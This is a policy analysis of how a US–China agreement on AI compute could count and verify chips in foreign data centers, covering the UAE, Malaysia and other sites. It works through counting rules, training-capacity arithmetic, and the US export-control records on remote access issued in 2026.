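American chips can now enter the UAE far more easily than when the two governments made their agreement. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, removed the license requirement for approved recipients. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lists them as the UAE's government agencies, G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anyone else in the country, including other state-owned corporations, still needs a license. The final recipient and all end users of a shipment must be on the list, so G42 can't simply pass its chips on to an unlisted company.

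G42 and Core42 have this privilege only until 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become US companies or get new approval. Export-control experts had never seen such a clause and could not say how a company would satisfy it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake or put its most sensitive business under a separate board with American control. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about a sale, but no deal has followed.

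If G42 became an American company, its home state would change from the UAE to the United States, even if no chips moved. An agreement that covered computing by US companies could then cover everything G42 runs, including work for the Emirati government.

Some of the security conditions predate the 2025 agreement. G42, which now hosts US developers, gave up its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance in 2024, according to CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site. ByteDance is the best-documented Chinese tenant of data centers in third countries.

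According to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Core42 says its safeguards include an assurance agreement between the US and UAE governments and a "regulated technology environment". This environment consists of physical controls on the buildings and software controls on the systems inside. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. These arrangements may be strict, but outsiders have little information with which to judge them. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) wrote that the July rule significantly relaxed the controls and that it was unclear what the United States got in return.

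The safeguards are meant to keep chips and models from reaching China, so, like other export controls, they give the Chinese government no information about American work in Abu Dhabi.

### What the Iran war changed

Iranian drone strikes on 1 March 2026 damaged three AWS data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings, AWS confirmed structural damage, power interruptions, and water damage from its fire suppression systems. Its cloud services in the Gulf were still disrupted in September.

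Khazna says all its existing data centers kept running and the conflict did not delay the new campus. But in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target and showing a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed.

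The UAE has been rethinking the campus as a result. Four people told Reuters in September that the campus would probably become a network of data centers around the country. Officials were considering air defenses and underground construction, and might put facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The first phase would stay where it was, with some extra protection. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review.

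A dispersed campus would be less useful for the largest training runs, which work best when the chips are close together. It would also be harder to verify. Wasil and colleagues expect an evader to use scattered sites and underground halls, among other methods, but the UAE has a good reason to use them too. An analyst with satellite images could not tell whether they were meant for protection or concealment, so a verifier would depend more on the UAE to declare each site.

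The electricity use should still be noticeable. Data centers in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 2 percent of national consumption. At full load, Stargate's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much, by The National's calculation, and the full 5 gigawatts would equal a quarter of the country's current consumption. State-backed companies are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centers. A solar and battery project, due in 2027, should supply another gigawatt around the clock. Records from those plants could help a verifier estimate the total load.

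### Projects in other countries

Meta is building a data center site in Alberta as large as the whole first phase of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi gets most of the attention, but it is not typical of the places where US developers use data centers abroad.

| Project | Form | Size | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Partner-built campus | 1 gigawatt | First 200 megawatts due in 2026; none confirmed in use |
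| Rest of the UAE campus | Partner-built campus | 4 gigawatts | On paper; likely to become several sites |
| Microsoft, UAE | Own infrastructure | $15.2 billion, 2023–2029 | Investment continuing |
| Meta, Alberta | Own site | 1 gigawatt | Under construction |
| Google, Finland | Own infrastructure | $15 billion | Planned; Trump opposes it |
| Anthropic, Nova Scotia | Lease from EverWind | 18,600 square meters | Lease signed; building planned |

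The Saudi projects are less clearly defined. Saudi Arabia has its own state-backed AI company, Humain, which works with American partners much as G42 does. Egan puts the Saudi agreements of May 2025 at more than $80 billion, but that total covers cross-border AI investments by many companies and does not indicate how many chips would run in Saudi Arabia. In July 2025, she wrote that the details and security measures for both Gulf countries were still being worked out. More than a year later, Brookings still discussed the Saudi and Emirati data centers as plans that the parties might not carry out. The BIS rule of July 2026 opened the way for chip exports to approved recipients in the UAE but made no comparable change for Saudi Arabia.

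Europe raises fewer security worries than the Gulf. Even so, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, Trump singled out Google's $15 billion plan for AI infrastructure in Finland as something he would not allow. The plan would give an American company its own computing in an allied country, so if he means to stop it, he presumably objects to foreign sites in general.

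American-owned data centers in Malaysia may serve Chinese developers, as Oracle's reportedly serve ByteDance. Even if the chip restrictions of November 2026 shift Malaysian capacity toward American companies, a verifier couldn't assume that the tenants would be American too. A verifier also couldn't infer a tenant's nationality from that of landlords such as Equinix and Digital Realty, two American companies that build and operate data centers abroad, according to The Standard's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026).

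### The argument over building abroad

Access to power is the strongest reason for US developers to build abroad. Projects totaling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, and new AI campuses can wait years. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. But according to Brookings, the United States is still among the fastest countries at taking a site from planning to power. Some developers also avoid the queue by building their own power plants next to their data centers. The shortage may push part of the expansion abroad, but it isn't evidence that frontier training has to move there.

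Permits are also becoming a problem. Several American counties already have moratoriums on new data centers, and voters favored limits in 53 of the 54 relevant local ballot measures decided by 20 November, according to Ballotpedia figures in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Countries that want the investment offer subsidies and quicker approval. The Gulf states also have sovereign wealth funds that can finance AI companies that depend on private capital.

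Developers also have reasons to run inference near their customers. Answers arrive faster when they travel a shorter distance, and some countries require companies to store data locally. Training depends much less on location, so a company could serve foreign users from data centers abroad and train its models at home, provided it could get enough power.

Egan argues for roughly this division. She wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, while American companies supply less powerful computing to other partners so that those partners don't turn to China. She supports working with the Gulf states, but with safeguards that prevent them from overtaking the United States in computing. She thinks Australia and Britain could help with frontier AI and relieve some of the bottlenecks in the United States.

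One argument against using data centers abroad is that a model's weights could be stolen. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Brookings warns that foreign intelligence services and insiders might steal weights, sabotage a site or manipulate the systems in it. Keeping training in the United States reduces the risk of theft but doesn't remove it, because a data center abroad that answers users' requests also needs a copy of the weights. Only unreleased models can stay entirely in the United States.

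Host states could also gain leverage over the United States. Once a developer depends on a foreign site, moving would be slow and expensive, and the host could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute. The UAE and the United States currently have leverage over each other. The UAE has the land and power, but G42's privileged access to chips expires in April 2027.

Physical attack is the risk with the clearest evidence, since it has already happened. An agreement with the host state cannot prevent it, and hardened buildings and air defenses may not withstand repeated swarms of cheap drones. This is a good argument against putting a large share of American training in the Gulf, but a much weaker one against putting it in Alberta or Finland.

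Neither study measures how likely these dangers are. The Brookings paper is the first of a planned series and mostly sets out questions. Its funding comes from Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds data centers abroad. Egan wrote before the Iranian strikes, which seem to strengthen her case for preferring close allies and somewhat weaken her case for partnership with the Gulf.

### Trump's threat of November 2026

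On 20 November, Trump announced that American companies could not build data centers abroad, but then said that they could if they paid "a tremendous tax". His stated reason was that China would otherwise take the data centers. He said that he had not yet told his own officials about the idea (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

No order had followed by 24 November, when Canadian provincial governments told CityNews that they were waiting for details. The office of Nova Scotia's premier pointed out that Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on foreign films in 2025 and never imposed it. Trump has not said what legal power he would use to impose the new tax. The constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027.

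Trump's threat also conflicts with his administration's July rule, which gave eight American companies easier access to chips and security equipment for data centers in the UAE. Until he says which projects he means, it seems safer to assume the foreign sites will continue.

Whether a tax applied to a project could depend on whether the American developer builds the site or leases it. Nova Scotia's government argues that EverWind, not Anthropic, is building and owning the site that Anthropic will use, and compares a ban to stopping American retailers from renting space in Canadian shopping malls. If the US government accepted that argument, a tax on building abroad might push American developers toward leases. That would be bad for verification, because the US government has the least authority over leased sites.

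### What a Chinese verifier would want to know

China would first need to know how much of the announced computing exists. The 5 gigawatts planned for Abu Dhabi would correspond to about 2.5 million chips, but the first 100,000 or so may not be running yet. If the Chinese government took the planned figures as current capacity, it would greatly overestimate American computing and might refuse a limit that it would otherwise accept. The United States would therefore benefit from sharing honest chip counts, even though it would be giving up information.

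Part of Stargate UAE may serve Emirati agencies and companies, and part may serve OpenAI's own research. Beijing would probably care most about the research use, and would want evidence that a cluster declared for inference had not spent three days on a large training run. Inference can also be part of developing a model, as Brookings notes, so a declaration that a site does no training would not rule out model development there.

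Military use would be harder to discuss. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards attacked the AWS site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. China would want to know whether other sites support such operations, but the United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors check, especially at a site next to an air base with American troops.

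China has little power to get answers on its own, because it has no authority over OpenAI or G42, and the UAE has promised the United States to cut its AI ties with China. The United States has more leverage over G42 than China has over the operators in Malaysia, because it could make cooperation with a verifier a condition of renewing G42's access to chips in April 2027. That might get an inspector into the data center, but the US government would still not be comfortable with Chinese staff near the weights of an American model. The evidence would therefore probably have to come from records and measurements that don't expose the model.

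## How computing abroad is missed or counted twice

Before a verifier can add up each side's computing, the United States and China have to agree on whose computing it is. They could assign a cluster to the country where it stands, the country of the company that owns the chips, the country of the company that designed them, or the home state of the developer that uses them. At a data center in Texas where OpenAI rents Nvidia chips from Oracle, all four rules point to the United States. For the cluster of about 36,000 B200s that Aolani plans to run for ByteDance in Malaysia, they point to four different countries:

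| Rule | Deciding fact | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The data center is in Malaysia | Malaysia |
| Owner | Aolani will own the chips | Singapore, by some accounts |
| Chip origin | Nvidia designs the B200 | United States |
| User's home state | ByteDance has its headquarters in China | China |

The owner's country is the least certain. Trivium China's *ByteDance taps cloud loophole to access Nvidia chips* (2026) describes Aolani as Singaporean, and according to The Decoder, one of the investors that set it up, K3 Ventures, is from Singapore. But Aolani's holding company is in the Cayman Islands, so an agreement that went by place of registration might assign the cluster there.

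### Gaps and double entries

An agreement that limited only the chips on American and Chinese soil, or only the chips that American and Chinese companies own, would miss the Malaysian cluster. But if the American account covered all American-designed chips and the Chinese account covered all chips that Chinese developers use, the cluster's 36,000 chips would be counted in both. The United States would then use up part of its own allowance on chips that ByteDance uses.

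Gaps can appear even if both countries report accurately. If the United States reported chips by user and China reported them by territory, neither would report a cluster in Malaysia used by a Chinese developer.

US policy has already mixed these rules. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have capped many countries' chip imports at 790 million TPP each from 2025 to 2027, or up to twice that if they aligned with US chip controls. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the basic cap at about 50,000 H100s and explains that a country could get around it by working with cloud companies that the US government had vetted. Identical chips in neighboring buildings could fall inside or outside the cap, depending on who owned them. The Trump administration suspended the rule before it took effect, as Tan notes. The US rule of November 2026, which has a threshold of 12 million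 TPP, depends on where the tenant has its headquarters.

At some sites, the public knows who owns the computing but not who uses it. The research group Epoch AI estimates AI computing from satellite images and company disclosures. Its profile *Oracle Batam* (2026) lists Oracle as the owner of an Indonesian data center with about 84,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that its chips have the same combined rated speed as that many H100s. Oracle reportedly leases the buildings from DayOne. The profile doesn't name a tenant, so although a count by owner would add all 84,000 to the American total, a count by user might add them to the American total, the Chinese total, both or neither.

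Smuggling can cause double counting even under a purely territorial rule. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A verifier who relied on both countries' customs records could count the $3.2 billion of servers missing from Malaysia's export records twice, once in Malaysia and once in China. The gap exceeds the estimated cost of the ByteDance cluster. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, and Epoch AI claims only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

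### How much a developer could train

Once the parties agree to count by user, they need a way to convert a developer's chips into training capacity:

capacity = sum over all sites of (share × chips × peak speed × utilization × time)

The share is the fraction of the site that the developer uses. Peak speed is the chip's rating in operations per second. Utilization is the fraction of that rating that the chips reach on a real job, and a verifier would have to check it separately. The verifier multiplies the five numbers for each site and adds up the results.

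Suppose ByteDance used the whole Malaysian cluster for 90 days at 40 percent utilization:

1 × 36,000 chips × 2.25 quadrillion FLOP per second × 0.40 × 7.78 million seconds = 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At 30 percent utilization the result is 1.9 × 10²⁶, and at 50 percent it is 3.1 × 10²⁶. These figures are calculated for a planned cluster, and nobody has reported a training run of this size there.

The choice of peak speed can affect the count more than utilization does. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives 2.25 quadrillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, the figure used above, and twice that for 8-bit numbers. A developer that could train entirely in 8-bit might get 5 × 10²⁶ operations from the same chips in the same 90 days. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives a higher rating even for 16-bit numbers, at 36 quadrillion operations per second for a board of eight chips, or 4.5 quadrillion each.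 That rating probably applies only if the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, which it usually can't do in training. If an agreement didn't specify which rating to use, two honest accountants could get counts that differ by a factor of two.

Another, smaller correction comes from how the chips are installed. Tom's Hardware reports that the cluster would consist of 72-chip racks, which the server seller Exxact lists as about 11 percent faster per chip than the eight-chip boards. That would raise the 90-day result to 2.8 × 10²⁶.

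Proposals for international agreements often leave the size of the cap open. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) refers only to "some agreed-upon threshold", but cites two domestic rules as examples of the approach. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which Trump has since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. The table compares these thresholds with Epoch AI's estimates for individual models. The estimates for the two Claude models are speculative.

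| Threshold or model | FLOP | Days on the planned cluster at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 4 |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 18 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 54 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 179 |

xAI's Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also finds that training runs for frontier language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest undisclosed runs of late 2026 may be much larger than Grok 4. The Malaysian cluster might not match those runs in 90 days, but it could pass either legal threshold weeks before the 90 days were up.

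Capacity sets an upper limit on the computing a model can receive, but a developer rarely uses it all on one model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10 percent went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. If ByteDance divided its computing time the same way, 90 days in Malaysia would include final runs totaling about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly enough to train another Doubao-pro. But the 10 percent share comes from one company in one year, and ByteDance could concentrate its chips on a single run.

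### Why sites and leases have to be added together

Wasil and colleagues treat unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs as two separate violations. The distinction is important abroad, where a developer may rent from several operators. Tencent's reported plans include 5,000 chips near Osaka, 10,000 in Sydney and 6,000 in Indonesia. If all of them had the speed of a B200 and ran for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, the totals would be:

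- Osaka: 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Sydney: 7.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Indonesia: 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- All three: 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A limit of 10²⁶ per facility would permit every site, even though Tencent's total would be 50% above the limit. A facility limit can also be too strict, because a large data center with a hundred small tenants might exceed it even if no tenant could train a model that raised concern.

It is harder to tell whether Tencent could use all three sites for one training run. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly combine their results, and slow links between sites leave them waiting. Scher and Thiergart expect technical advances to let many data centers act as one, so that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might need monitoring. They think that developers would still prefer a few large data centers if training were unrestricted, but that a cap would give cheaters a reason to spread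 out. Tan (2026) likewise warns that tenants could split frontier training across clusters to hide its total size. These arguments are plausible, but neither work includes a test on clusters in different countries.

Google has said that it trained its Gemini 2.5 models, released in 2025, on chips in more than one data center. This shows that a leading developer found it worthwhile to split training across data centers, but Google controls its own sites and the network between them. Splitting training would be harder for a developer renting computing from three companies in three countries.

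Network delays don't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using foreign chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, claims that they probably do, but a reader disputes this in a comment below the article. Delay matters much more between chips that train together than between an engineer in Beijing and a cluster in Johor, because the engineer can send the data once and wait for the result. Alibaba and ByteDance were also reportedly training language models in Southeast Asia in 2025.

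Verifiers would need to add up a developer's computing across sites even if the links between them were inefficient. If spreading a run over Tencent's three sites halved utilization to 20 percent, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 122 days instead of 61. A company determined to evade a cap could probably accept that delay. Much of a developer's work, such as running separate experiments and producing synthetic data, can also be split among clusters without fast links between them.

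Consecutive leases need no links either. A developer can save a half-trained model as a file, end its lease and continue on another operator's chips. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-center company GDS, told Asia Times that US export controls restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models. The 5,000 chips near Osaka would need about 257 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Three subsidiaries could each rent them for 86 days, and no single contract would cover more than about a third of the total. The compute account for a model therefore has to include every lease used to train it.

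Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. At 40 percent utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 31 million B200 chip-hours. Ten sites with 4 million unexplained chip-hours each would pass individually, but their combined 40 million would be enough for a forbidden run of that size. A verifier would therefore have to add up the unexplained hours from every site that one developer could have used.

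### Shared clusters, subsidiaries and joint ventures

ByteDance might share the Malaysian cluster with other tenants. If it had half of the chips, its capacity over 90 days would fall to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The verifier can check that all tenants' shares plus the idle time add up to the whole cluster. These shares must be based on hours of use, because an operator may resell capacity that one tenant has reserved and left idle. If both tenants declare their contracted capacity, the same chips are counted twice. For tenants outside the agreement, the operator could report one combined figure without naming them.

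Subsidiaries are simpler in principle, because an agreement could assign their computing to the country where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. If ByteDance's AI team in San Jose trained a model on the Malaysian cluster, the work would count toward China's total. Without this rule, it could plausibly be assigned to the United States, where the researchers are, or to Singapore, if a subsidiary there signed the lease. The rule also removes the incentive to set up companies just to hold leases. However, a change of control can immediately move computing between national accounts. In January 2026 ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's US operations, so any chips those operations use should leave ByteDance's account, even if the same engineers keep running the same jobs.

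How a joint venture's computing should be counted depends on what an agreement limits. Suppose an American and a Chinese company jointly train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and each keeps a copy. If the computing were divided equally, each company would be assigned 10²⁶ FLOP and could claim to have respected a cap at that level, although it would own a model trained with twice as much. Under a cap on training runs, the whole run should therefore count for both partners. If the agreement limits each country's total chips, the cluster should count only once, perhaps split between the countries according to the hours each partner uses. An agreement with both kinds of limit would need a separate count for each.

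Amazon, Google and Microsoft run models from Anthropic and OpenAI for their own cloud customers, which raises the question of whether the cloud company or the developer is the user of the computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) decides this by who pays for the computing and who books the revenue. Anthropic pays for the computing and books all the revenue, so the estimate of Anthropic's computing doesn't exclude it. OpenAI didn't pay for Microsoft's computing and, before 2026, booked only 20 percent of the revenue, so the estimate of OpenAI's computing excludes it. The choice of whom to count as the user may change the estimates by around 10 to 25 percent.

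A verifier would do better to assign chips to whoever could switch them to training than to rely on billing, because companies can rewrite their contracts without changing the hardware. If Microsoft ran Moonshot's Kimi model on its own machines, Moonshot presumably couldn't use them to train a new model, so they should count as Microsoft's. But a 36,000-chip cluster that ByteDance leases to serve its own users should count as ByteDance's, because ByteDance could switch all the chips to training and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than four days.

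### Whether foreign capacity is large enough to matter

A single tenant could rent enough chips to matter. The planned Malaysian cluster would be more than 15 times the size of INF Tech's, and the estimates for all Chinese companies together are also large.

ChinaTalk puts the computing available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese companies rent about 1.03 million of these remotely, or a little over a third. The estimate for each source is:

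| Source of China's computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Remote access | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 |
| Legally imported chips | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

The figure for remote access is the weakest of the four. It comes from a simulation that randomly combined plausible sizes for known clusters with a multiplier for undiscovered leases, and it ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest unknown is the cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor. A companion article by ChinaTalk started from the demand for computing and also arrived at a total of 2.8 million. That supports the total but gives little evidence of how much of it is rented, and the article's author admits to a good deal of guessing.

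*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is an estimate of all the computing available for rent in the world, and Chinese companies can't have rented all of it. King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure, which she bases on reported rentals.

These estimates far exceed the individual leases on public record. Reports describe Chinese tenants using about 9,600 Blackwells, equivalent to about 24,000 H100s, or 2 percent of ChinaTalk's figure for remote access. The estimates also include chips in the United States, which a territorial count would cover, and they date from the spring of 2026, before the new US licensing rule. Chinese companies could therefore be renting well under a million H100-equivalents in third countries. But even 300,000, half of ChinaTalk's lowest figure,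 would be about a seventh of all Chinese computing.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, well above ChinaTalk's 452,000. If smuggling is serious enough to justify inspections and customs checks, so is rented computing on a similar scale.

The objection is more convincing for American developers. OpenAI alone had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, nearly ten times the first 200 megawatts planned for Stargate UAE. AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have committed over $160 billion to AI infrastructure in Asia and the Pacific since January 2024, according to McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover*, but that figure doesn't show how much of the infrastructure AI developers will use. The full campus in Abu Dhabi, if built, would make the objection less convincing.

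Because of this imbalance, the two countries would have to bargain over which counting rule to use. A territorial count would probably leave out a larger share of Chinese computing than of American. Counting by owner would favor China even more, because five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the American total would include the chips that Oracle rents to ByteDance. The United States would presumably insist on counting by user, which China would have good reason to resist, at least until it was offered something in return.

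## What operators abroad must already report

Counting by user requires a record of the users. Most of the records that companies keep or will soon create come from US export controls. BIS writes those controls to decide who may have advanced chips, so the records cover the buyer, the buyer's parent company, the number of chips and, since November 2026, the buyer's own customers. They contain almost nothing about what the chips compute.

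### Earlier rules that produced few records

The headquarters test began with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. Since then, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent does, wherever that company operates. For example, an exporter needs a license to sell B200s to a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance for use in Norway. BIS restated the requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026.

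But it could rent them, the industry generally assumed. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity falls outside the export regulations because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale. If a lease needed no license, nobody had to file an application naming the tenant, which is probably one reason public knowledge of these leases depends so heavily on unnamed sources.

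The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have produced much better records. Large cloud companies could have applied for a status that let them ship chips to many countries without a separate license each time. In return, they would have had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. Companies from the United States and its closest allies could have placed no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside those countries. To check that limit, BIS would have needed each company's worldwide total, which is a large part of a compute account. The rule also controlled the weights of certain advanced models, so license files might have shown which foreign data centers held a copy.

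None of these records were created, because in May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Instead, it issued guidance that suppliers should treat a data center's training of models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible military-intelligence use or work on weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS also told exporters to look harder at data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 5,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. Careful suppliers may have asked more questions as a result, but they kept the answers in their own files.

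In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route for selling H200-class chips to China itself. The conditions include customer checks, a volume cap and lists of remote users. The lists are a useful precedent because they name the companies that would use the chips remotely as well as the buyer. But few such lists probably exist, since China was blocking H200s at its border by November. They would also mostly describe chips in China, which a Chinese domestic count would cover anyway.

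### The threshold in the November rule

BIS released its interim final rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. The rule appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An interim final rule binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS is accepting them until 19 January 2027 and could still change the text. On 1 December, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) still described the November text as the rule in force.

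The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to anyone who ships advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data center outside the United States. The shipper needs a license if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the ratings of all the chips they can use. The listed countries are Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company is from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

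BIS didn't translate the threshold into numbers of chips, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) does:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

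ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would come to about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the threshold. For chips such as the H100 and B200, the threshold can also be converted into training capacity:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 16 bits = 750,000 trillion operations per second

At 40 percent utilization, a tenant with computing exactly at the threshold would need about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and it is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer import in a year without a license. Operators may find such a low threshold burdensome, but it is useful to a verifier because any single site where a Chinese developer could train a large model within a few months should be well above it.

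The threshold applies to a data center, or to several "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads and operate as one. A digital connection is enough to link them, so an operator can't avoid the license requirement by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. The threshold also seems to cover the combined access of all tenants from listed countries, so ten Chinese startups with 40 B200s each would put a data center over it, even though none of them could train a large model quickly.

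The reverse case, in which one tenant rents from many unrelated operators, is more worrying for verification because the rule doesn't add up the tenant's leases. Suppose a Chinese developer rented 300 B200s at each of 30 unlinked data centers and took less than half of each site. The chips it rented at each site would total less than 12 million TPP, but it would have 9,000 chips overall, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks. Managing 30 contracts would be inconvenient, and the developer would struggle to combine the chips in one training run, but it could use them for experiments and synthetic data. The threshold would not require a license for any of the shipments.

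### Customers, and customers of customers

The rule depends on whether a supplier knows of a forbidden use, and the export regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. To show that it didn't know, a supplier must now get information on how the data center screens its own customers. The screening must establish whether people or companies from listed countries own or control any of those customers, directly or indirectly. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

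This forces the Malaysian operators that signed confidentiality agreements with their clients to either disclose who the clients are, perhaps in breach of contract, or risk losing access to new chips. Lenders may also ask who the clients are, as Macquarie did when it lent to Nscale. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies that finance data centers to review their exposure to customers from the listed countries.

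The ownership checks would easily trace the lease in Norway to ByteDance, because the tenant is a ByteDance subsidiary. Tencent's reported arrangement in Japan is harder to trace, because the contract is with an intermediary in Tokyo. The rule covers access given "to or for" a Chinese company, so an intermediary doesn't remove the license requirement, but the operator would have to find out whom the intermediary serves.

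According to Holland & Knight, the explanation BIS published with the rule extends the requirement to a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Read literally, that could include a European developer that rents chips in Norway and sells access to its model to a firm in Shanghai. A register based on this reading would mix Chinese training runs with ordinary sales by non-Chinese companies, and a verifier would have to separate them.

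The duty continues after delivery. If an operator switches chips from Japanese customers to Chinese ones and crosses the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a license, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier that ships without a license must warn the recipient about this rule. This is clearly more useful to an auditor than an ordinary export record, which describes the shipment but not who rents the chips a year later.

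### What reaches the US government

Most of this information doesn't go to BIS automatically. Suppliers must be able to produce the customer checks, and BIS can ask for them, but no one has to send in a regular list of tenants. The records that a verifier might use are therefore divided among several holders:

| Record | Holder | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Data center and its supplier | Tenants and who owns or controls them |
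| License application | BIS | The proposed shipment or service |
| Recommender filing | BIS | A claim that the computing serves only recommendations |
| Monthly report | BIS | Chips sent to US companies in five countries |
| Voluntary disclosure | BIS | Past shipments that may have broken the rules |

License applications could soon become the most informative of these. Data centers that already gave Chinese companies "significant" computing before the rule appeared must get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. If most of them apply, BIS will have the first systematic list of large Chinese leases abroad, but the list will be short if the tenants leave instead.

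This provision's wording gives operators some room to do neither. WilmerHale point out that BIS doesn't define "significant", though it seems to mean the 12 million TPP threshold, and doesn't say which prohibition such a license would lift. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear which existing arrangements get the 90 days. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for Aolani, which expects to install another 22,000 chips in early 2027, but weaker for an operator whose building is already full.

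A data center needs no license under section 744.24 for computing that it provides only for ranking, filtering or suggesting existing content or products, as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS. This exemption for recommender systems doesn't cover systems that generate new content. ByteDance is an obvious candidate, because TikTok depends on recommending videos. The filing would be one of the few export-control records that describe a workload, but it is only a declaration. The same chips could later be used to train a language model, and the rule provides no technical means of detecting the change.

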